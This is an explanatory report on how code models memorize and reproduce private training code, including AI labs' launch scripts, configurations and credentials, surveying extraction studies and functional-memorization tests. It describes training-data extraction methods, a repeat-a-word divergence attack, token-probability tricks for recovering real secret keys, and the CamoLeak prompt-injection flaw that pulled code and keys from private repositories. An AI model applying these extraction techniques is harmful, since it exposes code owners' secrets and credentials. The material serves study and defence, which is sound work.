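# How code models reproduce the private codebases and internal conventions they were trained on

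## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

A code model is a language model that writes software. It learns from existing software and can reproduce some of it. It may copy a passage from a training file word for word, restate the file's logic in new wording, or only follow the habits of the programmers who wrote it, such as which libraries they use and how they name things. The concern is mostly copyright and licensing when the code is public, and secrecy when it is private. Secrecy matters most when the code belongs to a company that builds AI models, because that company's repositories (the shared, version-tracked folders where programmers keep their work) show how it builds them.

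Suppose an engineer asks a model for a script that trains a small classifier to sort customer emails into complaints and everything else. The request doesn't name a company or a library, and several public libraries would work. But this model was further trained on an AI lab's repositories, and its script begins by importing a module that exists only inside that lab. The script will fail on the engineer's machine, and it contains a name from the lab's private code. It may also contain default values, a storage path, or a hint of how the lab splits a job across machines.

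The nearest real parallel is Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini with extra training on the company's internal engineering data, described in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). In a blind trial in September 2025, 29,000 Google developers used either the customised model or plain Gemini. User feedback indicated that plain Gemini took significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Plain Gemini serves here as a reference model, meaning a model as similar as possible that was not trained on the data in question, and the gap suggests that the customised model learned Google's private imports from its extra training. But these developers were doing Google's work, where an internal import is the correct answer. The trial did not test whether the customised model would produce the same import for a stranger's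 email classifier.

A similar caution applies to *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), which reports a fine-tuned model that completes code with a repository's proprietary definitions, naming and style, without the developer writing a prompt. Because the task is code completion, the developer's half-finished code still gives the model a cue.

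### How private code gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a keyword, a bracket, part of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and the calculation runs again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. For a file made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up

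P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The weights hold no folder of files. But if a model gives a high probability to each successive token of some particular file, it can write that file out again, and nothing in the formula separates a general rule of Python from the name of one company's storage cluster.

A prompt is the text given to a trained model. A prefix is a prompt that consists of the opening of a training file. A researcher supplies it to see whether the model continues it the way the original file does. The engineer with the email classifier supplies no prefix, and that difference matters a great deal for the question here.

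Developers usually train a code model in stages. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an account of the model behind the code suggestions in GitHub Copilot, sets them out plainly:

- Pretraining runs next-token prediction over a very large and varied body of text.
- Mid-training continues on a more selective body. GitHub used nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages, a mixture of public and internal code.
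- Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants. GitHub's examples taught the model to insert code at the cursor without overwriting what follows.
- In reinforcement learning the model produces attempts, and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. GitHub rewarded code that compiles, stays on task and follows the style of the project at hand, down to its indentation and imports.

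Private code can enter at any of these stages. The last one may work against the invented case, because a reward for matching the user's project should discourage imports from somebody else's. This is an inference, and GitHub did not report testing it.

This report uses "fine-tuning" broadly, to mean further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as one organisation's repositories. That data can still be large; Google's internal mixture had around a trillion tokens. Training on that much internal data evidently changes a model substantially. When Kini and colleagues first continued training from the finished Gemini model, the result scored 36.3% on writing code from plain-language requests, against 74.6% for ordinary Gemini. They recovered most of the loss, reaching 70.3%, by starting from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixing some of the original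 data back in.

Dettmers (2026), writing about a family of open coding agents from the research institute Ai2, says that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a private codebase takes only a couple of GPU days. But *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on small, specific datasets raises the risk of memorization.

### What a lab's repositories hold

Much of any lab's code, such as its web pages, billing and tests, is the same as any other company's. The sensitive part is the training setup, which in this report means the code, settings, data handling and cluster arrangements a lab uses to train its models. Launch scripts start a training job and specify which machines it runs on and how many chips it uses. Configuration files set the learning rate, the batch size, the number of layers and the proportions of the data. Data pipelines fetch, filter and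 deduplicate text before a model trains on it. Evaluation code sets which tests a model is run on and sometimes the score it needs.

A classifier-training script is the same kind of program as these, only smaller, so a request for one is more likely to trigger reproduction than a request for a web form.

A company's internal training data can also include much more than source files. Kini and colleagues sort Google's into six categories, which include code reviews, fixes for failed builds, design documents, and records of the tools and searches developers used. They also include production logs and traces from Dapper, a Google system that records how a computation travels between services. Logs and performance data make up 5% of the paper's sample mixture, which is labeled illustrative. A model trained on such data is trained on descriptions of running infrastructure as well as code. But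 the categories cover software engineering at Google as a whole, and the paper does not single out the code that trains Gemini.

### Who might be looking

How much a model could give away depends on who is asking and what access they have.

A customer sends prompts to a model and gets text back through whatever filters the company has put in place. The customer can learn about a lab's internal code only if the lab sells a model trained on that code, or a descendant of one. Google may never sell its internally trained models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, citing another outlet's anonymous sources, reports that Google is relying more on models trained on its internal code and cannot release them publicly. The reason given is how much Google's codebase differs from public code, not secrecy. The same sources expect these models to help Google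 build better ones that it will eventually release. GitHub, by contrast, used internal code to train a product that millions of developers use, though its post does not specify whose internal code or how much.

At large companies, many employees can use the in-house coding assistant but don't have permission to open a particular repository. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an unnamed international technology company that pretrained its own 92-billion-parameter coding model, which now serves more than 100,000 internal developers. If the training data for such a model included a restricted repository, employees who couldn't open its files might still get some of what the model had learned from them.

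Someone with stolen weights has the most freedom. They can run the model on private hardware without usage limits or logging, try any number of prefixes, read the probability of every token, and fine-tune the model to remove any tendency to refuse. From here on, "outsider" means anyone in these three positions, including the employee, who works for the company but is an outsider to the repository.

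### RAND's account of the risk

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most developed account of what these people might be after. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make an AI system materially better, for example by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. These insights can concern training (such as an architecture or a way of cleaning data at scale), later work on the base model (such as reinforcement learning from human feedback), or ways to run the finished model cheaply or well. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard method for computing how to adjust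 a network's weights), unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

By that definition, the private module in the invented script is probably not an algorithmic insight, because knowing a module's name doesn't help anyone improve a model. A configuration file with an unpublished learning-rate schedule might help, if the schedule is new and works. The training setup is therefore a wider category than RAND's. It also includes details of clusters and file layout that could interest an intruder or a competitor without teaching them how to train a better model.

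Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary might obtain insights, including "Autocomplete and Code Assistant Leakage". An assistant that was trained on an organisation's full codebase, or that can retrieve files from it, might suggest sensitive implementations to users who have no direct access to the repositories. The leak could be accidental, or an adversary could cause it by poisoning the model. The situation of the employee with the in-house assistant is almost the same.

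The entry treats two different mechanisms as one. An assistant can fetch a file while it is answering and pass on the contents, which is context leakage, and the remedy is to control what it can fetch. The assistant can also reproduce the contents from its model's weights, in which case there is no fetch to block.

Neither of the two examples attached to the entry shows a model reproducing private training code from its weights. The first, CamoLeak, is a case of context leakage. Omer Mayraz described this flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, which let attackers use prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the assistant processes) to extract source code and access keys from victims' private repositories. In the second, a 2021 study by Roei Schuster and colleagues, planted training files made code-completion models suggest insecure code, such as weak encryption modes, in contexts the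 attacker chose. That attack doesn't extract anyone's secrets, but it shows that particular training files can influence what a model later suggests, which the invented case also requires.

RAND bases this attack vector on expert judgement, not on a documented incident. The judgement deserves some weight because RAND drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists, and reports that security practitioners at frontier AI companies see internal assistants as a growing concern. It also acknowledges that real examples of attacks on AI infrastructure are still scarce.

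### Would the weights give away the recipe?

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee claims that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture "but not much else" of use to a rival's research, unless the lab trained the model on internal documents. In that case, the weights would contain the lab's trade secrets, and the thief could extract them by prompting. Banerjee doubts that this exception matters much in practice, because anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. He says he spent seven minutes dictating the post and an hour polishing it, so it is better read as a clear statement of a hypothesis than as evidence for one.

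A reader's comment under the post challenges the exception. The commenter points out that current frontier models do not tell people the algorithmic insights behind their own training, and that those insights are probably not in the training data. Even a thief who had the version of the model from before post-training might not be able to extract them by prompting. But the commenter is more optimistic than Banerjee about what a thief could learn from a weight file without prompting the model. A convenient file format could immediately reveal the architecture, and the weights might allow some guesses about the training data.

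The doubt about training data is weaker for models used only inside a company, because Google has described training one on internal code and design documents. For public models, the doubt may well be right. The doubt about prompting is harder to dismiss, and only experiments can settle it. But the commenter is imagining someone who asks the model for its secrets, and the engineer in the invented case doesn't do that. A model could fail to answer every direct question about how its developer trains models and still write an import line in the developer's house style, because answering questions about code and continuing code are different tasks.

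### The argument in four premises

Written out, the worry that an AI lab's model could expose the lab through everyday code needs all of the following to hold:

1. AI labs train models on their own code.
2. The training leaves traces of that code in the model.
3. Ordinary tasks, meaning normal programming requests that neither quote the private code nor ask about it, bring those traces out.
4. The traces tell an outsider something useful about the lab's infrastructure or training setup.

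Each of the four premises can fail on its own. A model might have memorized a launch script but reproduce it only when given the script's first twenty lines, which an outsider does not have. Or the private import might appear in an outsider's script but be useless to the outsider, who cannot tell it from the plausible module names that models invent. No published study appears to have tested all four premises together on an AI lab's repositories.

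The premise that labs train on their own code has the most direct support, and the best evidence for it is Google's paper. Meta provides a second example, through post-training. The Information, which reviewed an internal memo, reports that Meta asked engineers across the company to use its in-house coding agent, MetaCode, and to submit corrections when the model makes a mistake. According to the memo, their use and feedback had already improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta will use the corrections to post-train a coming model, internally named Watermelon. That model's training would then include code that Meta's engineers wrote at work. But neither company's account establishes that the training data include the files the invented case depends on, which are the launch scripts, configurations and pipelines the lab uses to train its frontier models.

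## Word-for-word reproduction of training code

The second premise, that training leaves traces of the code in the model, is easiest to check when the trace is a copy. Verbatim memorization means that a model reproduces training code token for token, or nearly so. Counting cases requires a stricter definition, and the usual one comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if a k-token prefix p comes directly before s in the training data and the model, given p, produces s under greedy decoding.

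In greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at every step. Chat products usually draw each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so repeating a measurement gives the same result. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, s was always 50 tokens long, or about 127 characters.

### A configuration file and a near miss

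Suppose a lab's training data include this invented file:

```
# nightly pretraining run
CLUSTER = "heron-west"
NODES = 96
CHIPS_PER_NODE = 8
LEARNING_RATE = 2.2e-4
WARMUP_STEPS = 3000
CHECKPOINT_DIR = "/heron/nightly"
```

A tester gives the model the first three lines as a prefix. If the model writes the other four lines exactly, they are extractable. If it changes only the learning rate, to 3e-4, the test records a failure, as it would for completely unrelated output.

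That is too harsh for some purposes, so researchers also use near-verbatim scores. A common one is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. Split at the spaces, the real continuation has twelve tokens. The near miss matches it on 11 of 12 single tokens, 9 of 11 pairs, 7 of 10 runs of three and 5 of 9 runs of four. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of those four fractions and penalises output that is too short. Here it comes to

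(11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73,

where 1 is a perfect match. The score correctly shows that most of the file came back. It can't show that the one number a competitor might have wanted did not.

The near miss also shows how greedy decoding can hide something the model has learned. Suppose the model gives the common learning rate, 3e-4, a probability of 52% and the true one, 2.2e-4, a probability of 45%, and is almost certain of everything else. Greedy decoding then writes the wrong value every time. Random sampling reproduces the true file in about 45% of attempts, so the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes measuring extraction over several attempts and reports that a single greedy attempt underestimates it, even when the number of attempts is modest. But someone without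 the file would see both learning rates among the ten outputs and couldn't tell which was real.

Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most probable whole passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the top-ranked first token has a probability of 99% and each of the next 49 top-ranked tokens has a probability of 1%. Greedy decoding would still produce that passage, although its overall probability is about 10⁻⁹⁸.

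### With and without the true prefix

The tester had the opening of the file, which a customer of the lab wouldn't have. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses different terms for these two situations. Text is discoverable if the model completes it from its true prefix, and extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. What the 2022 definition calls "extractable with k tokens of context" is discoverable in this later vocabulary. From here on, "discoverable" means that the tester supplied the true prefix.

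Nasr and colleagues compared random prompts with true training prefixes as ways to extract memorized text from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. They prompted it with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, had it generate several hundred billion tokens, and searched the training set for matching runs of at least 50 tokens. They then checked the results against 16,647 training sequences that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes. The model had completed 5,010 of those, and random prompting recovered 1,799 of the 5,010, a little over a third. It also recovered 618 sequences that the prefix test had missed.

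The rate of discoverable memorization overstates what an outsider would extract, but by less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues could check every output against the training data, whereas an outsider trying to extract code from a private repository has no copy to check against.

A chat-trained model can copy little of its training data in normal use and still have memorized a lot of it. When Nasr and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with random snippets, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a 50-token match with their nine-terabyte collection of web text. Then they asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often drifted into other text, some of it copied from training data, and the rate of copied output rose about 150-fold. As far as they could tell, the method worked only on that model.

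### Early studies of code models

Before coding assistants became popular, researchers already knew that language models could recite code. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes GPT-2, a general text model, continuing a piece of source code from a GitHub repository.

GitHub (2021) studied how often this happens to working programmers who use its own tool, Copilot. The study examined 453,780 Python suggestions from a trial in which nearly 300 employees used an early version in their daily work. An automatic filter kept suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. Text the user had already typed also counted toward the run. The filter left 473 suggestions, or 185 without repeats. Manual sorting then removed 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet,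 or the obvious way to do a common job. GitHub calls the remaining 41 "recitations". That is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks in which a developer used the tool.

All 41 passages appear in at least ten different files, and 35 appear in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly reproduced passages near the top of a file, where it had little of the user's code as context. Once, it suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in training.

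This is good evidence about real use, because the prompts came from people doing their jobs. It is weak on small leaks because a filter set at 60 words misses a private import line and would also miss the whole invented configuration file.

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prompted CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model of Python code, with only the special token that marks the start of a text. In 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, a clone detector found 40,125 different snippets of at least six lines that were identical to training code. About 57% of the outputs contained such a snippet. This rate is far higher than Copilot's, but the two numbers measure different things. With only a start token, a model tends to write what files usually start with. In a sample of 381 memorized snippets that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, 216 contained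 licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements.

Another run used a more natural prompt, the opening line of a function from a file outside the training data. Among the 381 memorized snippets from that run, 32 included exception handling, up from 9 with the bare start token, and 60 included method calls, up from 25. The prompt evidently affects what kind of code the model returns. These figures describe the makeup of the memorized snippets, not the chance that a given request produces one.

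*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) reports that CodeGen-16B-Mono, a 16-billion-parameter model with a final stage of training on Python, reproduced 47.1% of the study's samples exactly when given their true prefixes, with an average BLEU-4 of 0.801. The 47.1% figure is the paper's headline number and the one most likely to mislead.

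### Why 47% is not a rate for the whole corpus

Al-Kaswan and colleagues drew those samples from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, which they cut into spans of 150 tokens. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to a smaller model of the same family, CodeGen-2B-Mono, and kept the spans whose last 50 tokens it completed correctly. Their test set was 1,000 of these spans. The main test was harder because each model got only the 50 tokens directly before those last 50. Even CodeGen-2B-Mono, which had completed every sample during selection, completed only 30.3% of them in this test.

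The 47.1% is therefore a share of passages that a related model had already been shown to have memorized. If, hypothetically, 1% of all passages survived the selection, the larger model would have memorized 0.47% of the corpus, plus an unknown share of the 99% that was excluded and never tested. The design works well for comparing models or types of content, but it wasn't meant to measure how much of its training data a model can reproduce.

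Some of the developers had not published their training data, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to presume that a widely copied file was in it. A middling BLEU score on code may also show little more than that the model can write Python. GPT-Neo, which its developers trained mainly on ordinary text, completed only 5.8% of the samples exactly but still had an average BLEU score of 0.454.

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 6B on both kinds of sample. One set deliberately included many repeated passages, and the model completed 33% of its sequences from a 50-token prefix. They drew the other set uniformly from The Pile, the model's 825-gigabyte training set, and the model completed the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences about 7% of the time. After allowing for text that a model could complete without having seen it, they concluded that at least 1% of The Pile was discoverable. The Pile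 was mostly ordinary text with some code, so this figure is not a rate for a code corpus.

### What raises the rate

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated often in their training data. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the chance of reproduction rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, and the models rarely recited text that appeared only a few times. The 41 Copilot recitations fit that pattern. Removing duplicates before training therefore reduces reproduction, within limits.

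Engineers at a lab may copy one block of settings into hundreds of experiment folders, with small changes each time. Such a block would resemble the passages Copilot recited, but a clever data filter that exists in a single file would not. This is an inference from public code, and it is not publicly known how often engineers inside a lab copy the typical launch script.

A longer prefix also brings out more memorized text. For the 6B model and the repetition-heavy sample, increasing the context from 50 tokens to 450 raised the discoverable share from 33% to 65%. This limits the damage, because a file is easiest to extract for someone who already has most of it. But a short prompt can also be effective if it identifies the text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, GPT-2 continued the prompt "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159",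 it got 799 digits right. An employee who knows a project's name may have a similar cue without having the code.

Within a model family, larger models reproduce more of their training code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted 10.1% of their samples from a model with 350 million parameters and 47.1% from one with 16 billion. Yang and colleagues counted 23,574 memorized snippets from a small version of CodeParrot and 40,125 from the full one. This trend may not hold for the largest current models. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with The Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized a smaller fraction of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. They could not tell whether careful curation or the slightly different data explained the result.

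### Copying or predicting

Some text is so standard that a good model would complete it without having seen the file. Code has a lot of this text, including licence headers, the usual imports, getters and setters, and lists of country codes. If a tester counts every match as memorization, this boilerplate inflates the result.

Comparison with a reference model trained on different data can help separate memorization from text that is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on passages weighted toward those repeated often in its training data, then gave the same test to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. This suggests that most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization.

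The alternative is to test the same model on text it was not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took Wikipedia passages that the open model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and matched them with similar passages from after its training cutoff. The model reproduced 10-token suffixes for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

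Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for source code. Code is more regular than an encyclopedia, so the problem is, if anything, worse. A private import line is perhaps ten tokens long, and a match that short proves little unless it contains a name no model would generate without having seen it. The Copilot study dealt with boilerplate by hand, and Yang and colleagues relied on a six-line minimum, which many licence headers exceed. None of the three code studies compared its matches with similar code that the model had never seen.

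Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. They scored every passage of *The Da Vinci Code* by the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave it after the text that precedes it. They counted a passage as memorized if it scored higher than every new passage in a later book by the same author. The model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For some of the rest, the expected wait would exceed the age of the universe. They therefore propose to call text extractably memorized only if it passes a valid comparison with unseen text and is nearly certain to be reproduced within a realistic number of attempts.

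### Values come back more often than logic

Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted their 1,000 samples by content. One category, data carriers, consists of dictionaries and other code that holds values rather than logic. The table shows how many samples in each category the smallest and largest CodeGen-Mono models reproduced exactly, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Content | Samples | 350M model | 16B model |
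|---|---|---|---|
| Data carriers | 135 | 51 (38%) | 93 (69%) |
| Licence text | 13 | 2 (15%) | 7 (54%) |
| Code logic | 679 | 43 (6%) | 296 (44%) |
| Documentation | 86 | 3 (3%) | 38 (44%) |
| Test code | 87 | 2 (2%) | 37 (43%) |

In the small model, the rate for data carriers is about six times the rate for logic. The gap is narrower in the large model, mainly because its rate for logic is higher. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a model may resort to memorizing dictionaries because they are dense with information and hard to generalise. Unlike loops, which have only so many sensible forms, lookup tables have entries that can't be worked out from a rule.

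Yang and colleagues instead found that licences and imports ranked highest, but they counted what the model produced most often when it had almost no prompt. The table gives the success rate when the model has the true prefix, and its licence row is based on only 13 samples.

A training setup's configuration files are largely data carriers, made up of names and numbers, and a reader can't deduce the numbers from the names. If the pattern in public Python holds for private code, a model would recite a lab's settings more easily than its algorithms if both appeared equally often in its training data.

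### Keys and passwords

A secret key is purely a data carrier. A Google API key, for example, lets a program use Google's services on someone's account. It consists of four fixed letters and 35 characters that are effectively random, so a model that writes out a real key hasn't guessed it.

Some programmers leave keys in their code, though they are not supposed to. In the 20,000 CodeParrot outputs, Yang and colleagues found 25 keys, 914 email addresses and 25 IP addresses that also appeared in the training data. They were not specifically looking for secrets and gave the model no context.

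Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, tested whether five code models, including StarCoder2, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, would reproduce secrets. They collected public files that each contained one of six kinds of key or credential. From each file, they gave the models up to seven lines before the secret, then the line with the secret, cut off just after the secret's fixed opening letters, and had the models continue. They counted a result as real if the service accepted it or if a GitHub search found it as more than a usage example, so it did not have to be the key from that particular file. A standard search over likely continuations produced 845 real secrets. Their own method, which steers the model toward tokens typical of real keys, produced 1,076.

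In a preliminary test, StarCoder2 produced no real Slack webhook addresses or Alibaba Cloud access keys. These were among the rarest kinds of secret in the files Nie and colleagues had collected. That fits what the other studies found about repetition, though Nie and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Models also invent credentials that have the right format but don't work. Nie and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Copilot generated 2,702 hard-coded credentials, but that count alone doesn't show how many were real. They found that the model's token probabilities help distinguish real keys from invented ones. In real Google keys, the probabilities were lower for the first few tokens, but by the tenth step every token had a probability above 90%. In invented keys, the probabilities stayed scattered. Anyone with stolen weights can read these probabilities, but a customer who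 sees only text usually can't.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, claim to have got around this. Their method uses only a model's written answers, and they report recovering credentials, which they masked for publication, from three deployed systems "spanning OpenAI and Claude Code". If that holds up, it is the strongest evidence so far that a paying customer could extract secrets from a commercial coding model. The paper is a September preprint, and its controlled tests use open models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on known keys. Fine-tuning can make memorization much easier to produce. In *PrivCode* (2025), one fine-tuned model reproduced every type of planted personal detail, including passwords, once each had appeared ten times in the data.

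## Reproducing what code does in different words

Functional memorization means that a model reproduces what a function in its training data does, but in code whose text differs from the original. A programmer can do the same by rewriting a former employer's function from memory, with new variable names and a different structure. Exact matching and BLEU mostly miss this, so a company that checks its model only for copied text may wrongly conclude that the model reveals nothing about its private code.

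The main evidence comes from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Imperial College London, who present their results as the first evidence of the effect.

### Four types of copy

Human programmers copy code too, and software engineers have long had a vocabulary for it. They call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. Suppose the lab with the invented "heron-west" configuration file also has this function, which raises the learning rate steadily for 3,000 training steps and then holds it there:

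```
def warmup_lr(step):
    if step < 3000:
        return 2.2e-4 * step / 3000
    return 2.2e-4
```

- A Type 1 clone is the same code apart from spacing, layout and comments.
- A Type 2 clone keeps the structure but changes names or values, for example by writing "n" for "step".
- A Type 3 clone adds, removes or changes some statements. It might have an extra line that prints the learning rate.
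- A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code, like this one:

```
def rate_at(n):
    return 2.2e-4 * min(n / 3000, 1.0)
```

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) applies these types to language model output. It treats Type 1 clones as recitation and Type 2 clones as adaptation, where the model keeps the training code but changes names to suit the user's project. The line between Types 3 and 4 is less settled. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme that grades Type 3 clones by percentage similarity and does not distinguish them from Type 4 below 50%.

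Yang and colleagues counted only Type 1 clones in CodeParrot's output, because a verbatim match is stronger evidence of memorization than a looser one. Their count is therefore hard to dispute, but it would exclude the second function above, which reveals both of the lab's numbers.

### Three conditions

Meeus and colleagues give the same prompt to a target model, which has trained on the function in question, and to a reference model, which has not. The target model has functionally memorized the function if:

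1. its version behaves like the original;
2. the text of its version overlaps little with the original;
3. the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

They measure behaviour by running the code. If x is the original function, x* the generated one and I₁ to I_N are test inputs, the similarity is

S(x, x*) = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)].

Exec is the output state, which is everything an observer could record about a run: the returned value, any error, printed text, written files, changes to stored data and calls to other services. The bracketed term is 1 if the two output states match and 0 otherwise, so S is the share of test inputs on which both functions produce the same output state.

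This score and BLEU are sensitive to different mistakes. When the model in the earlier example got only the learning rate wrong, BLEU was still 0.73. The same mistake in warmup_lr would change the output at every step after step 0, and S would fall almost to zero.

But S depends on which inputs the tester picks. Suppose the model's function has a warm-up of 2,000 steps and the lab's has 3,000. The two functions agree at step 0 and at every step from 3,000 on. If eight of the ten test inputs are among those steps, S is 0.8, which is high enough for Meeus and colleagues to call the functions equivalent.

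### Why the test needs a reference model

Like the earlier comparison of GPT-Neo with GPT-2, the third condition separates memory from ordinary prediction. It comes from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which defines the memorization of an example x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′].

Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, and M measures how well a model does on x. In practice, a researcher trains many models on different random subsets and compares those trained on x with those that weren't. The same models can be used for every example, since each was trained on some examples and not others.

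Training dozens of large models for one measurement costs too much, so Meeus and colleagues used copies of a single model saved at different points in its training. The copy saved before a training stage is the reference, and the copy saved after it is the target. This gives one comparison per function instead of an average over many, and the later copy has also learned much else.

### The experiment

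Meeus and colleagues mainly tested OLMo 3, an open model with versions of 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reference model had finished pretraining, and the target model had also finished mid-training. The functions came from two parts of the mid-training data, CraneCode and Stack-Edu. CraneCode is Python code that its creators filtered and heavily rewrote, and Stack-Edu supplied code in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The team also tested two older code models on Python, StarCoder with 15 billion parameters and CrystalCoder with 7 billion.

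To find functions whose owners might care about a leak, the researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines and used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether each contained meaningful private logic, such as pricing rules, unpublished algorithms or production settings. Between 7% and 10% passed. Most sets had 5,000 functions, but the Rust set had 2,612 and the Go set had 3,735.

Each model then received the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The prompt left out the docstring, the short description that programmers often write under the signature. The models wrote the rest by greedy decoding.

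Real code is hard to run in isolation because it depends on packages, databases and other parts of its project. When Meeus and colleagues ran CraneCode functions in isolation on ten machine-written inputs, only 2.2% gave a usable result. Having a model write the missing setup code, with one retry, raised that to 12.8%. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, reached 90.2%.

The agent had instructions to design ten inputs from the original function without looking at the generated functions. It built stand-ins for anything missing, then ran all three versions. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines, and the runs produced at least two different outputs. Versions with S of 0.8 or more counted as equivalent, and a BLEU score below 0.75 counted as low textual overlap. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 repeated the scoring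 on CraneCode, and its scores correlated with Claude Code's at 0.79, so the choice of agent affects the scores somewhat but doesn't explain the result.

### How much the models reproduced

OLMo 3 32B had functionally memorized between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the set. CraneCode had the lowest rate, and Rust and C had the highest. The 7B model had trained on the same data but memorized less, from 0.7% to 2.8%. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had memorized 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that these two may simply be worse at programming, since a model that often writes broken functions can't reproduce much behaviour.

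The text-based version of the same test, with the same reference models, found near-verbatim memorization rates of 0.3% to 1.0%. Of the 10,000 Python functions tested on OLMo 3 32B, 210 were memorized functionally and 65 textually.

Without a reference model, an audit would have reported more than twice as much memorization in C. The 32B target model matched the original's behaviour in 8.1% of the C functions that gave a clear result, and the reference model did so in 6.3%. After excluding functions that the reference model also matched and those that the target model had copied nearly verbatim, 3.4% remained.

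Textual checks missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions flagged by textual similarity did not behave like the original. Some of those shared only boilerplate, but others were real copies that the execution test was too strict to detect. In one case, the target model reproduced a function that looks up book ratings on Goodreads. It copied the web address, the request format and the way to read the reply, but replaced the hard-coded access key with a variable. The BLEU score was 0.88 and S was 0. Someone worried about exposing how a company calls an outside service would consider this a leak, but a check based only on behaviour would miss it.

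These rates apply only to functions that passed the filter. Like the 47.1% that Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported, they don't measure how much of the whole corpus a model can reproduce.

### A cheaper check

The agent needed about two minutes for each Python function and more than four for each Rust function. One set of 5,000 Python functions takes around 200 hours of agent time, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster method. They tried measures of code structure, numerical embeddings that place similar code close together, and language models prompted to judge whether two functions do the same thing.

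The best method was a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On CraneCode, it found 68% of the functions that matched the original's behaviour, at a false-positive rate of 1%. BLEU found 29% at the same rate.

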